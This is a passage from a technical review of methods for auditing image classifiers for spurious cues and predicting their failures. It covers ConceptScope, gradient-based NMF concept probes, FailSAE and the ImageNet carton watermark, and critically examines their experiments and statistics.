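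This would also explain why ConceptScope scores about the same at all three correlation strengths. The NICO++ training set determines which latents the method uses, but the latents never change. Many of its misses may occur because the contexts are not mutually exclusive. A mammal on rock is usually outdoors, for instance, but identifying mammals on rock would count as a mistake if the known group were mammals in outdoor scenes.

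On datasets without labelled contexts, ConceptScope linked necklaces in ImageNet to mannequins, bridegrooms to East Asian culture and balance beams to competitions. In the scene dataset SUN397, it linked ice rinks to New York City. People would be unlikely to list such associations beforehand, which is the best argument for using a learned dictionary. Choi and Lim checked the associations by looking at images with and without the concept, but did not measure whether a classifier uses them.

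### Dividing the test set into four groups

Choi and Lim use classifiers again in another experiment. They divide each class's test images into four groups, based on whether the activations of the target and bias concepts are high or low. An activation is high if it exceeds the average over the training images of that class.

| Group | Target concept | Bias concept | A leatherback turtle might appear as |
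|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | high | a clear turtle on a beach |
| 2 | high | low | a clear turtle underwater |
| 3 | low | high | a small or hidden turtle on a beach |
| 4 | low | low | a small or hidden turtle underwater |

ConceptScope tested 34 classifiers trained on ImageNet, from older networks such as VGG to modern transformers. Accuracy consistently fell from group 1 to group 4, both on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same classes. Classifiers that did well on group 1 also tended to do well on group 4. ConvNeXt-Large had the highest accuracy both on average and on group 4. Dividing images into these groups lets researchers study unusual images without collecting a new test set, which can be expensive.

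The drop from group 1 to group 4 is weak evidence of a shortcut, because the object is harder to see in group 4. Even a classifier that doesn't rely on sand should do worse on a turtle that is mostly hidden. Comparing groups 1 and 2 is more informative, because the target concept is strong in both and only the background differs.

The lower accuracy on group 2 is fairly convincing evidence that the missing background makes turtles harder to classify. A turtle that fills the frame leaves little room for sand, so group 2 may well contain more close-ups, which should have made accuracy higher, not lower. Other differences, such as poor visibility in underwater photographs, could also contribute.

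The order of the groups also doesn't show how much a particular classifier relies on the background. Suppose one classifier scores 90%, 88%, 60% and 55% on the four groups, and another scores 90%, 70%, 60% and 35%. Accuracy falls from group to group for both, but when the target concept is high, losing the background lowers the first classifier's accuracy by 2 points and the second's by 20. An auditor should therefore report the gap between groups 1 and 2 for each classifier.

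Even that gap may be too small, because the dividing line depends on the training images. If three-quarters of the training turtles had a sand activation of 0.4 and the rest had none, the average would be 0.3. A test image with an activation of 0.2 would then count as low, although it clearly shows some sand. Including such images in group 2 would make the classifier look less dependent on sand than it is.

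### Should an audit start from the data or the errors?

Choi and Lim argue that an audit should start from the training data, partly because test errors cannot reveal a shortcut when no test image conflicts with it. Errors also can't show which training images contain the cue or how common it is, and fixing the dataset requires knowing both. Yenamandra and colleagues add that a search for failures could miss a small group whose images the network has memorized.

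The argument still applies when the test set contains some conflicting images. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class. If 15% of the leatherback turtles there are also underwater, that makes seven or eight images. A classifier that got 30% of them wrong would make about two mistakes, too few to show that it had a problem with water. The training set has around 1,300 images per class, so about 190 turtles would be underwater, enough to measure how the backgrounds are distributed.

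The main objection is that a classifier may not use a cue that is common in its training data. ConceptScope produces the same list of bias concepts for every classifier trained on a dataset, however little the classifier relies on the background. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) planned to use Waterbirds to test how well concepts capture a spurious correlation. An audit of the training data would have listed water as a bias, but the paper's three image models did not seem to have picked up the correlation at all. The researchers could not explain this and dropped the test.

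In other cases, an association found in the training data also appears inside the model. ConceptScope identifies graffiti as a common context for the freight car class, and *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026), which maps the relations between concepts inside vision transformers, finds that graffiti is linked to freight cars. This makes it more likely that the models have learned the association, although a link between two internal concepts does not show how much graffiti affects a prediction.

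A list based on frequency also doesn't show which biases to fix first. At 2.45 bias concepts per class, ImageNet's 1,000 classes would have about 2,450, too many to fix by collecting new photographs. Error rates would show which ones do the most damage. ConceptScope would also probably miss rare cues, such as the patterns that Yang and colleagues planted in one to three training images, because they would barely change the class average.

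A classifier may also rely on unlabelled cues. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) uses gradients to rank concepts in a trained classifier, without labels for the suspected cue. On CelebA, the concepts it identified correlated only weakly with gender, the cue usually suspected, yet suppressing the top-ranked ones raised worst-group accuracy by up to 10.4 points.

ConceptScope also depends on CLIP to decide what is relevant to a class. If CLIP had learned to associate leatherback turtles with sand, hiding the sand would lower the similarity and raise the alignment score. If the association were strong enough, ConceptScope would label sand a target concept and omit it from the list of possible biases, and the user would have no warning.

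Choi and Lim tested this by pasting 100 albatrosses onto either ocean or forest backgrounds. CLIP was biased towards the ocean backgrounds, with an average similarity to "albatross" of 0.281, compared with 0.252 for the forest. But ConceptScope correctly treated the ocean concept as context, because its alignment score on those backgrounds was 0.83, well below the seabird concept's 1.05. Sufficiency presumably keeps the score low here, since an empty sea would have a low similarity to "albatross" even in a biased model. On the forest backgrounds, the ocean concept scored 0.88, although the images contained no ocean. A score near the context average of 0.87 therefore seems to mean only that the concept is irrelevant.

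ConceptScope also repeated the sorting with three versions of CLIP trained on different data. They agreed closely, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.875, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on a quirk of one model. All three could still share a bias, because the captioned web pictures used to train such models probably include many turtles on beaches.

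For some classes, it isn't clear whether a concept is a bias or part of the class. In Food101, a collection of food photographs, ConceptScope lists fried eggs as a bias of bibimbap, a Korean rice dish, but many cooks would consider the egg part of the dish. Whether a classifier should rely on the egg depends on what the classifier is for, which can't be determined from CLIP's similarity scores.

The two kinds of audit work best in sequence, with an audit of the data to find possible biases and then an experiment to test whether the classifier relies on them. *S²COPE* (2026) does this for photographs of skin lesions, where coloured calibration patches tend to appear next to benign lesions. Its concept generator had no prior information about the patches but produced descriptions such as "orange circular marker". The researchers then inserted patches into images of malignant lesions that the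 classifier had labelled correctly, and it misclassified 74.9% of them. They used the concepts to filter images with patches out of the training data and retrained the classifier, which lowered the figure to 59.9%. The filter had caught only 83.4% of the images with patches, so the classifier could still learn to associate patches with benign lesions from the rest.

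## Ranking concepts by how they would correct errors: gradient probes

A researcher can start from a trained classifier and look for changes that would have corrected its mistakes, whereas ConceptScope audits the training data. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, May 2026) does this with an audit set that has only class labels, and it leaves the classifier's weights unchanged. Its dictionary comes from a non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) of the classifier's own activations instead of an SAE, so subtracting a concept acts directly on the network under audit.

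### A small dictionary for each predicted class

The factorization comes from Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*. They collect the images that a classifier assigns to a class, including the ones it gets wrong, because a dictionary built only from correct predictions could miss the causes of failures. They cut crops from these images, resize each crop to the network's input size and record its activations as one row of a matrix $A$. NMF then approximates $A$ as the product of two smaller matrices:

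$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert A - U W^{\top} \rVert_F^2$$

The norm adds up the squared errors over all entries. Each column of $W$ is a concept, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of every concept in one crop.

Because no entry can be negative, concepts cannot cancel one another. This tends to produce concepts for separate parts of a picture, such as foliage or a wing. For a new image with activations $a$, a solver keeps $W$ fixed and finds the non-negative coefficients $u$ that bring $uW^{\top}$ closest to $a$. Many of these coefficients are exactly zero, so we can treat each concept as either on or off.

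*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin et al., 2023) shows that k-means, NMF and SAEs all solve the same approximation problem under different constraints. The dictionaries in this section are much smaller than the SAEs in earlier sections, with ten concepts per class instead of thousands of latents, and they fail to capture much of the activations. On the last layer of a ResNet-50, Fel and colleagues measured a reconstruction error relative to the activations of 0.57 for NMF and 0.54 for principal component analysis, which minimizes this error.

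CRAFT can explain some strange mistakes, such as a ResNet-50 classifying a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts were dirt and ski pants, which people often wear when shoveling snow. Fel and colleagues tested whether CRAFT's explanations help people predict a classifier's answers on new images. For a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, participants who saw explanations were right 95.5% of the time by the third session, compared with 62.9% for those who saw none. The explanations didn't help with a classifier of two fox species whose errors were less obvious, where participants were right 49.4% of the time with explanations and 58.8% without.

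### One step towards the right answer

The next step is to find the concepts behind the errors. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2021) describes an earlier method that searches for a small set of concepts to add to or remove from an image's activations so that the prediction becomes correct. For example, if the network misclassifies a zebra as an African hunting dog, adding "stripes" might correct the error. In 20 tests with a planted cue, such as snow in every dog image, the cue was among the top three concepts for 95% of the errors on average. But Abid and colleagues had to define 170 concepts beforehand and collect example images for each.

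Vitry and colleagues get their concepts from NMF and replace the search with one gradient step. For a misclassified image with activations $a$, they compute

$$a' = a - d\, \nabla_a L$$

where $L$ is the classification loss for the true class and $d$ is the step size. This is like a training step, except that it changes the image's activations and leaves the weights alone. They set any negative entries of $a'$ to zero, find its concept coefficients and compare them with the original ones.

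Suppose a classifier has two concepts, "bill" for a waterbird's bill and "water", and predicts "waterbird" when

$$1.0\, h_{\text{bill}} + 1.5\, h_{\text{water}} - 1.2 > 0$$

With a step size of 2, the probe changes two invented errors as follows.

| Image | Concept | Before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waterbird on land | bill | 0.8 | 2.0 | stays on |
| waterbird on land | water | 0 | 1.8 | switches on |
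| landbird on water | bill | 0 | 0 | stays off |
| landbird on water | water | 1.2 | 0 | switches off |

The step strengthens the bill concept in the first image, but the bill was already on. Only water changes state in both images.

### The bias score

For the waterbird class, a false negative is a waterbird that the classifier calls a landbird, and a false positive is a landbird that it calls a waterbird. Let $I_k(a)$ be 1 if concept $k$ is on and 0 if it is off. The bias score is

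$$S_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\underset{\text{false neg.}}{\mathrm{mean}}\,\big[I_k(a') - I_k(a)\big] + \underset{\text{false pos.}}{\mathrm{mean}}\,\big[I_k(a) - I_k(a')\big]\Big)$$

If the step switches a concept on in a net 80% of false negatives and off in a net 70% of false positives, its score is 0.75. In the example above, water scores 1 and the bill scores 0.

A spurious cue should score higher than real class evidence because the step has more room to change it in misclassified images. A waterbird that the classifier misses already has a waterbird's bill, so the step can't add one, but the image may well lack water, which the step can add. When the classifier mistakes a landbird for a waterbird, there is no waterbird's bill to remove, but the step may well be able to remove a lake in the background.

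This reasoning fails when the network detects the real evidence incorrectly. If leaves hide a waterbird's bill, the bill concept may be off, and the step will switch it on. If a landbird looks medium-sized, as in the errors Konforti and colleagues traced, the step may switch off a concept for size. Either change raises the score of a legitimate concept. A high score therefore identifies a concept involved in the errors, but a person still has to judge whether the classifier should use it.

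The gradient may contribute less to the ranking than its name suggests. Vitry and colleagues take the activations from the last ReLU layer, after which a ResNet computes only averages and weighted sums. With two classes, the gradient is then

$$\nabla_a L = p_{\text{wrong}}\, v$$

where $p_{\text{wrong}}$ is the probability of the wrong class and $v$ is the wrong class's weight vector minus the true one's, as in the margin earlier. The step moves every missed waterbird in the same direction, and only its length differs between images.

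The step is also very long. The researchers set $d$ to 20,000 after finding that larger steps made the score more reliable, up to a plateau. On a misclassified image, $p_{\text{wrong}}$ is above one half, so a weight difference of 0.05 would change an activation by more than 500, while activations in this layer are usually closer to 1. Unless the code scales the gradient down, for instance by averaging the loss over a batch, $a'$ would retain almost nothing of the original image, and every missed waterbird would have nearly the same active concepts.

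For a concept that is on after every step towards "waterbird" and off after every step towards "landbird", the score would reduce to

$$S_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + q_{\text{FP}} - q_{\text{FN}})$$

where $q_{\text{FP}}$ and $q_{\text{FN}}$ are the shares of false positives and false negatives in which the concept was on to begin with. The gradient would only select the concepts that support the class, which the head's weights already show, and a simple count of active concepts would do the ranking. That count would be a useful baseline.

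### Suppressing the top concepts

Vitry and colleagues flag every concept that scores above 0.55. They merge the two classes' dictionaries, combine near-duplicates, and subtract the flagged concepts from each test image's activations:

$$a_{\text{sup}} = a - \sum_{k \in B} u_k w_k$$

Here $B$ is the set of flagged concepts and $w_k$ is the direction of concept $k$. They then rescale $a_{\text{sup}}$ to the length of $a$ and pass it to the classifier's head. The part of $a$ that the dictionary fails to reconstruct stays in place, along with any trace of the cue in it. Poor reconstruction therefore does not itself change predictions, as it can when an SAE's output replaces the activations.

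As a control, they suppressed the same number of randomly chosen concepts. The table gives averages over ten runs, with a ResNet-18 for Waterbirds and a ResNet-50 for CelebA.

| Dataset | Concepts suppressed | Average accuracy | Worst class | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | none | 82.1% | 69.1% | 45.9% ± 1.5 |
| Waterbirds | flagged | 86.4% | 77.6% | 63.8% ± 4.0 |
| Waterbirds | random | 84.8% | 66.8% | 43.7% ± 8.5 |
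| CelebA | none | 95.3% | 81.3% | 43.4% ± 2.5 |
| CelebA | flagged | 94.9% | 86.4% | 53.8% ± 4.1 |
| CelebA | random | 94.1% | 79.3% | 45.4% ± 17.9 |

The Waterbirds result is convincing. Suppressing an average of 4.3 flagged concepts raised worst-group accuracy by 17.9 points, while suppressing random concepts slightly lowered it. If waterbirds are the worst class with and without suppression, accuracy on landbirds also rose, from about 86% to 89%. In that case, suppression must have done more than move the dividing line between the classes, which would have raised accuracy on one class and lowered it on the other.

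The network was weak to begin with, though. In *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025), an ordinary ResNet-50 baseline reached 80.3% on its worst Waterbirds group without any suppression.

The CelebA result is harder to interpret. The paper labels its ± figures as standard errors, but the standard error of ten accuracies between 0% and 100% cannot exceed about 16.7 points, so the reported 17.9 is probably a standard deviation. If so, suppressing random concepts would beat the flagged concepts' average of 53.8% in about three runs out of ten, assuming normally distributed results. The 8.4-point difference between the two averages would be about 1.4 times its standard error. Suppressing the flagged concepts clearly improved on the unedited network, but ten runs are too few to show that the choice of concepts mattered.

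Much of the CelebA gain could also come from the network predicting "blond" more often. The worst class is presumably blond, which has 2,660 people in the test set, so its 5.1-point rise means about 136 more correct predictions, only about 19 of them for men. Average accuracy fell slightly, which implies roughly 215 new errors among people who are not blond.

Accuracy on blond women rose from about 84% to 89%. If the network's scores for blond men and blond women follow bell curves of equal width, shifting the decision threshold enough to produce this rise would also raise accuracy on blond men from 43% to about 52%, close to the reported 53.8%. A fairer control would shift the unedited network's threshold until it labels as many people blond as the edited network does, then compare the two networks' accuracy on blond men.

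Suppression can also do harm when the score identifies the right cue. Colored MNIST is a set of handwritten digits in which each digit has its usual colour in 95% of the training images. Vitry and colleagues ranked the concepts with three audit sets, and the flagged concepts correlated with colour. But suppressing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%. Suppressing random concepts lowered it even more. The researchers suspect that colour and digit shape share directions, so subtracting one also removes the other.

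### Hair, lips and the missing gender concept

To see what the flagged concepts represent, Vitry and colleagues looked at the image patches that most activate each one and labelled them with an open-vocabulary classifier. The Waterbirds concepts match the known cue well. The usual landbird concept shows bamboo and other dense vegetation, and the usual waterbird concept shows open sea. Autumn leaves appear as a separate concept in about half of the runs, and coastlines in about a fifth.

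On CelebA, a common concept for the blond class shows long blond hair, and the researchers think it may represent the hair's shape and length more than its colour. Concepts for the other class show lips and facial hair, eyes with make-up, foreheads, dark backgrounds and dark hair.

None of these is a concept for gender. The researchers measured how well each concept's on/off state matched the annotated cue, using a correlation whose absolute value runs from 0 to 1. Among statistically significant pairs, the flagged Waterbirds concepts averaged 0.39, compared with 0.15 for other pairs. On CelebA, the averages were 0.16 and 0.12, and no concept exceeded 0.4.

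Vitry and colleagues attribute this to patch size. Their patches are 50 pixels wide and cover about 5% of a standard 224-pixel image, so a patch can show lips or a hairline but not a whole face. The network may recognize gender from many features at once, and NMF on small patches would split these into separate concepts, each carrying only part of the information. Suppressing several of these concepts together could still reduce the network's reliance on gender, even though none of them closely matches the label.

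The score may also have made gender harder to find. If the CelebA audit set is the standard validation set and the error rates match those on the test set, only about 18% of the blond people whom the network misses are men. A perfect concept for "woman" would already be on for the other 82%, so its false-negative average could not exceed 0.18. The false-positive average cannot exceed 1, which limits the bias score to 0.59. If one in ten of the people whom the network wrongly calls blond were a man, the limit would fall to 0.54, below the threshold. The score might therefore fail to flag even a perfect gender concept.

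Another problem is that the dark-hair concept carries real evidence that someone is not blond, even if the same direction also carries information about hairstyle. Suppressing it would make the network more likely to answer "blond", which fits the pattern in the accuracy figures. Vitry and colleagues consider the concept biased because suppressing it improved worst-group accuracy, but removing legitimate evidence against "blond" would also improve it. A better check would compare men and women with the same hair colour and length.

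### How much the method depends on known cues

The method runs without labels for the spurious cue, but Vitry and colleagues used such labels to choose its settings. On Waterbirds, they tried different patch sizes and numbers of concepts. They used masks that separate each bird from its background to measure how much background appeared in the patches of the most background-heavy concept. Patches of about 50 pixels and at least ten concepts worked best. They chose the threshold of 0.55 because Waterbirds concepts above it mostly showed background. On Colored MNIST, where they knew the colours, they chose patches of 6 pixels and eight concepts.

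Someone auditing an unfamiliar classifier has no such masks. The CelebA experiment is the closest test of that situation, because the researchers reused the Waterbirds settings without adjusting them, but its evidence is weaker. The two setups were also fairly similar, since both tasks have two classes and both networks are ResNets. A patch size that suits lakes and forests may not suit faces or a small watermark.

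The threshold did not transfer perfectly either. On Colored MNIST, high scores reliably indicated colour only at around 0.7. At 0.55, the method flagged an average of one or two concepts in networks trained on data without a colour bias. Suppressing these lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% with one audit set and to 75.5% with another. In the biased networks, it flagged between 2.7 and 5.7 concepts on average, although there were ten digit colours to find. It never flagged one for the digit 9, whose usual colour was grey.

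An auditor could choose the settings using only class labels, as ShortcutProbe (Zheng et al.) does by keeping the settings with the highest worst-class accuracy on held-out images. The method learns directions that lead the network to make the same prediction for images of different classes, then retrains the last layer to stop relying on them. On CelebA, this raised worst-group accuracy from 45.6% to 83.4%. However, the method requires changing the model and does not produce named concepts for a person to inspect.

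The gradient probe also needs enough errors that lack the cue it is supposed to add. Vitry and colleagues describe their Waterbirds audit set as having the same correlation as the training data, although the standard validation set splits each class evenly between backgrounds. With an even split, their accuracy figures suggest that about 88% of the missed waterbirds would be on land. In a set where 95% of waterbirds are on water, only about 27% of the missed ones would be on land, and most false negatives would already contain the cue. The researchers saw a milder version of this problem on Colored MNIST, where the score was less reliable when the audit set had the same bias as the network.

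For a classifier that makes almost no mistakes, they recommend stress tests or images from a different source. ShortcutProbe instead splits each class into a high-loss half and a low-loss half, so there is always a set of "errors" to study. But if the classifier is 99% accurate, it classified nearly all the images in the high-loss half correctly. The bias score would lose much of its meaning on these images, because the classifier often relies on the water to classify a waterbird correctly.

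## Predicting failures from latent activations: FailSAE

The gradient probe needs the true class of every image it studies, but a deployed classifier receives images without labels. Its users may still want a warning when an answer is probably wrong. FailSAE, by Ma and colleagues, tries to provide one from SAE latents.

The classifier is CLIP without further training. It picks the class name whose embedding is closest to the image's embedding, which is called zero-shot classification. FailSAE sorts CLIP's answers into four categories: correct, wrong on an ordinary image, wrong on a corrupted image, and wrong on an adversarial image (one deliberately altered to cause a mistake). The categories follow the error types in Han and Zhang (2024), *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*. A blurred photograph that CLIP classifies correctly counts as correct, so FailSAE identifies the kind of image only when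 it predicts an error.

### From 49,152 latents to a warning

The SAE follows a design from *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024). This version of CLIP computes 197 vectors per image, one for each patch in a 14 × 14 grid and one for the whole image. Each vector has 768 numbers. The SAE takes these vectors from the second-to-last layer and has 49,152 latents, 64 for each of the 768 numbers in a vector.

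Like ConceptScope, FailSAE averages each latent over an image's vectors. It then keeps the 300 largest averages and sets the rest to zero:

$$\hat h = b \odot \bar h$$

Here $\bar h$ holds the averages, $b$ is 1 for the 300 chosen latents and 0 for all others, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A five-layer network, the prediction head, turns $\hat h$ into a score for each of the four categories. The 300 chosen latents differ from image to image, so the head can use far more than 300 in total.

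Training has three stages. Ma and colleagues first train the SAE on ImageNet with the usual reconstruction loss and L1 penalty. They then freeze it and train only the head. In the last stage, they train both together on the sum of the SAE loss and the head's classification loss. The choice of the top 300 latents has no useful gradient, so they treat it as fixed for each image, and the classification loss adjusts only the selected latents.

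FailSAE collected examples of failure by running CLIP on the training images of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using both the originals and copies altered by speckle noise, blur, spatter, saturated colours or one of two kinds of attack. Training the head alone used a random 5% of these examples, and the joint training used another 5%.

### How well FailSAE predicts errors

The main score is AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing gives 50%. The table shows both the comparison with other methods and the ablation, in which Ma and colleagues removed parts of their system.

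| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA-B | 85.2% | 74.8% | 59.3% |
| ORCA-R | 85.3% | 77.3% | 60.5% |
| SSL | 87.1% | 78.7% | 75.4% |
| SuperMentor | 91.7% | 80.6% | 77.6% |
| Raw CLIP embeddings, no SAE | 77.6% | 68.2% | 64.6% |
| FailSAE without joint training | 82.1% | 73.4% | 70.2% |
| FailSAE without separate head training | 90.8% | 80.2% | 77.4% |
| FailSAE, all three stages | 93.9% | 85.6% | 81.4% |

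The two ORCA methods compute confidence from human-defined concepts, and SSL trains a separate network to judge whether an answer is trustworthy. SuperMentor, from Han and Zhang, is also a separate network, and it learns to predict another network's mistakes from the image. FailSAE beats SuperMentor by 2.2 to 5.0 points. Ma and colleagues did not test *ViLU* (2025), a learned failure predictor made for models like CLIP, so SuperMentor is only the best of the four methods they compared with FailSAE.

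FailSAE would still miss many errors. If the paper treats correct answers as the positive class, as it seems to, a threshold that accepts 95% of CLIP's correct ImageNet answers also accepts 64.6% of its wrong ones. On three other vision-language models, FailSAE's ImageNet AUROC was between 70.5% and 75.0%, but the paper gives no baselines for these models.

FailSAE's lead is also smaller when the task is to name the right category out of four. On ImageNet, its accuracy is 73.0% and SuperMentor's is 72.5%. Keeping 500 latents per image instead of 300 lowers FailSAE's accuracy to 72.0%, below SuperMentor's.

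Errors on ordinary images matter most for finding hidden slices, but the AUROC figures combine them with the other errors. If the test set contains all seven versions of each image, only one image in seven is an ordinary photograph. A head that mainly detected tampering could score well, because CLIP is much more likely to misclassify attacked images. On CIFAR-10, the head's recall averaged 66.3% over the four categories. If its recall was 95% for correct answers, it averaged only about 57% for the error types.

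### Most of the gain comes from training on failures

On CIFAR-10, replacing CLIP's raw embeddings with the latents of a frozen SAE raises AUROC by 4.5 points, from 77.6% to 82.1%. Joint training adds another 11.8 points. The proportions are similar on the other two datasets, so training the SAE on failure labels accounts for roughly 70% of the improvement.

Without joint training, FailSAE would have performed worse than all four baselines on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. An SAE trained only to reconstruct CLIP's activations is therefore not an especially good basis for predicting CLIP's errors.

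Some of the 11.8 points may come from extra data, since the version without joint training was presumably trained on only the first 5% sample. The version without separate head training was presumably trained on only the second sample, and it still scored 8.7 points higher than the frozen SAE on CIFAR-10 and about 7 points higher on the other datasets. Joint training therefore seems to help even with the same amount of data.

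The 4.5 points from the frozen SAE are harder to attribute to its concepts. If the raw-embedding version also averages over patches, a coordinate that is +1 in one patch and −1 in another averages to zero. The SAE applies ReLU before averaging, so its latents can keep information that the plain average loses, even if they don't represent recognizable concepts. Replacing the SAE with a frozen layer of random directions and the same ReLU would show how much this matters.

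Joint training also adjusts about 38 million encoder weights (768 × 49,152). A fair test of the SAE would compare it with a network that has an equally large layer and is trained on the same failure labels, but without reconstruction or sparsity. Work on language models shows why such controls are needed. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) could not get consistent gains from adding SAE latents to strong simple baselines for detecting concepts.

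### Label entropy and the loss of class evidence

Ma and colleagues also ask how the active latents change when CLIP makes a mistake. They divide the latents by label entropy, which measures how many classes appear among the ten images that activate a latent most. If $p_{m,c}$ is the share of latent $m$'s ten images that belong to class $c$, its label entropy is

$$e_m = -\sum_c p_{m,c} \log p_{m,c}$$

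With logarithms to base 2, ten images of one class give 0, an even split between two classes gives 1, and ten different classes give 3.32. (The paper doesn't state the base, but it reports an average of 2.598, and natural logarithms could not exceed 2.30.)

Ma and colleagues call low-entropy latents class-specific and the others ambiguous or style-related, but they don't report the threshold. Lim and colleagues, who weight the classes by activation strength, found that some high-entropy latents represent a shared visual style and others have no recognizable meaning.

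For each category of answer, Ma and colleagues took the 1,000 latents that were active on the most images.

| CLIP's answer | Class-specific latents | Ambiguous or style-related latents |
|---|---|---|
| correct | 703 | 297 |
| wrong, ordinary image | 586 | 414 |
| wrong, corrupted image | 616 | 384 |
| wrong, adversarial image | 627 | 373 |

For ordinary errors, ambiguous latents replace class-specific ones in 117 of the 1,000 places. Ma and colleagues conclude that CLIP represents less class evidence when it fails. In one example, corrupting photographs of triumphal arches removed a latent for the underside of an arch from the class's most active latents and added one whose top images share only a style.

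The mix of classes could produce the same pattern. CLIP probably makes more mistakes on classes that look alike, such as ImageNet's many dog breeds. A latent for dogs' noses fires on all of these breeds, so it has high entropy. The errors would then show more ambiguous latents because more of them would be dogs, even if every dog photograph activated the same latents whether CLIP got it right or wrong. Comparing right and wrong answers within each class would settle this, but the paper does this for only two classes, triumphal arches and sports cars.

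Low entropy also doesn't guarantee that a latent represents legitimate evidence. If nine of the ten top images for a water latent showed waterbirds, its entropy would be 0.47, and it would probably count as class-specific. The nose latent would count as ambiguous, although a nose is good evidence of a dog.

### What joint training does to the latents

The SAE used for this analysis was trained with failure labels to favor latents that behave differently on right and wrong answers, so some difference between the two was expected. Repeating the counts with the original SAE would show how much of the shift existed before that training.

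*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), offers some independent support, because its SAEs are trained without failure labels. The method compares an image's latents with the average latents of the predicted class at several layers of an ordinary classifier. It flags the image as unlike the training data if the similarity is low.

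Karmacharya and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 judge whether the descriptions of the most active latents fitted each image. The descriptions fitted ordinary images more often than unusual ones, especially in later layers. But unusual images aren't necessarily misclassified, and the researchers warn that a mismatch in a late layer may have started earlier in the network.

In FailSAE, joint training lowered the average label entropy from 2.598 to 1.955, equivalent to going from six equally common classes among a latent's top images to about four. When people inspected the 1% of latents with the highest mean activation, they found a consistent class in 44.1% of them, up from 23.8%. Reconstruction error rose by about a quarter, from 0.0015 to 0.0019, an increase Ma and colleagues consider minimal.

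More class-specific latents may help predict errors, but they could make spurious cues harder to find. Water, snow and grass appear with many classes, so training that favours class-specific latents could weaken the ones for backgrounds. The retrained latents also partly reflect which images CLIP got wrong in this collection, rather than only what CLIP encodes. An auditor should keep a copy of the original SAE and check whether a suspicious latent had the same top images before joint training.

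### Turning an automobile back into a truck

Ma and colleagues also try to correct errors. For patch attacks, they slide a mask over the image until the head's confidence that CLIP is correct rises above 0.85, then classify the masked image with CLIP. This corrected 81.2% of the patch-attack failures on ImageNet, but it edits the image rather than the latents.

Ma and colleagues show latent correction on a single example. CLIP classified a corrupted picture of a truck as an automobile, and FailSAE flagged the prediction as wrong. They set the latents associated with "automobile" to zero and passed the SAE's reconstruction to CLIP, which then predicted "truck". If the head still predicts an error, the procedure removes more latents and tries again.

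They report no success rate, and the example gives little evidence about why CLIP made the mistake. Removing enough evidence for any class will eventually make CLIP predict another, and "truck" is the obvious next choice after "automobile". If a correctly classified automobile were wrongly flagged as a failure, the same procedure could change its label to "truck". The reconstruction itself can also reduce accuracy. Even with every latent left on, using the SAE that Lim and colleagues trained lowered CLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 68.25% to 64.82%.

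### Predicting a failure and finding a slice

FailSAE gives each image a risk score, but it doesn't identify a property shared by the images in a failure slice. For example, it might flag a blurred truck, a dark photograph of a dog and a landbird on water without indicating that the landbird belongs to a group with a high error rate.

A good overall AUROC can hide a complete failure on one slice because it averages over all pairs of wrong and correct answers. If 5% of the errors came from a hidden slice and the head ranked those no better than chance, an AUROC of 96.2% on the other errors would still give 93.9% overall, which is FailSAE's result on CIFAR-10.

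A classifier's own confidence can also be a poor predictor of its errors on some groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) let classifiers decline to answer when their confidence was low. On CelebA, declining more images raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy on the worst group, where the more confident answers were more likely to be wrong. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

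FailSAE might have the same weakness with shortcuts. A landbird on a clear lake can strongly activate latents that usually accompany waterbirds, so the image may not show the general loss of class evidence that marks other errors. The head could still learn that a landbird's beak together with water predicts an error, if its training data contained enough such mistakes. Ma and colleagues did not test it on Waterbirds, CelebA or any other dataset with a known spurious cue.

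A simple enough error predictor can reveal a failure slice. For example, the Failure Directions method, from *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022), uses one linear classifier per class to predict errors. In one test, the audited network was trained to judge age from faces in a version of CelebA where most older people were men and most younger people were women. Older women and younger men made up 33% of the images but 89% of those the method flagged as errors.

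Jain and colleagues attribute this to the linear classifier, which can use only a simple rule and so flags a more uniform set of images than the network's own confidence does. The classifier's direction can also be matched with captions, and here the best matches mentioned gender. FailSAE's five-layer head can combine latents differently for each kind of error, which probably helps its AUROC but leaves no single direction to inspect.

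FailSAE could still help with unlabelled images. A researcher could collect the flagged images for one predicted class and look for latents that are active more often in them than in the rest of the class. Labelling a sample of all the images in the class that activate such a latent, including those FailSAE did not flag, would give an estimate of the classifier's error rate on them. In a labelled audit set, the errors are already known, so the head isn't needed to find them.

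## Watermarks and textures in ImageNet classifiers

Many of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons (cardboard boxes) have a watermark across the middle, a line of Chinese characters that is usually the name of a carton factory or of a contact person there. No benchmark designer planted this cue, and it takes up much less of the image than a lake does, so it is a harder test for methods that explain errors through visible concepts. Textures and the traces that cameras and image software leave in a picture are also harder tests for these methods.

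### The watermark on the cartons

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) discovered in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that classifiers use this watermark as a shortcut. None of the 50 carton images in ImageNet's validation set has the watermark, and a standard ResNet-50 classifies only 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% of all validation images.

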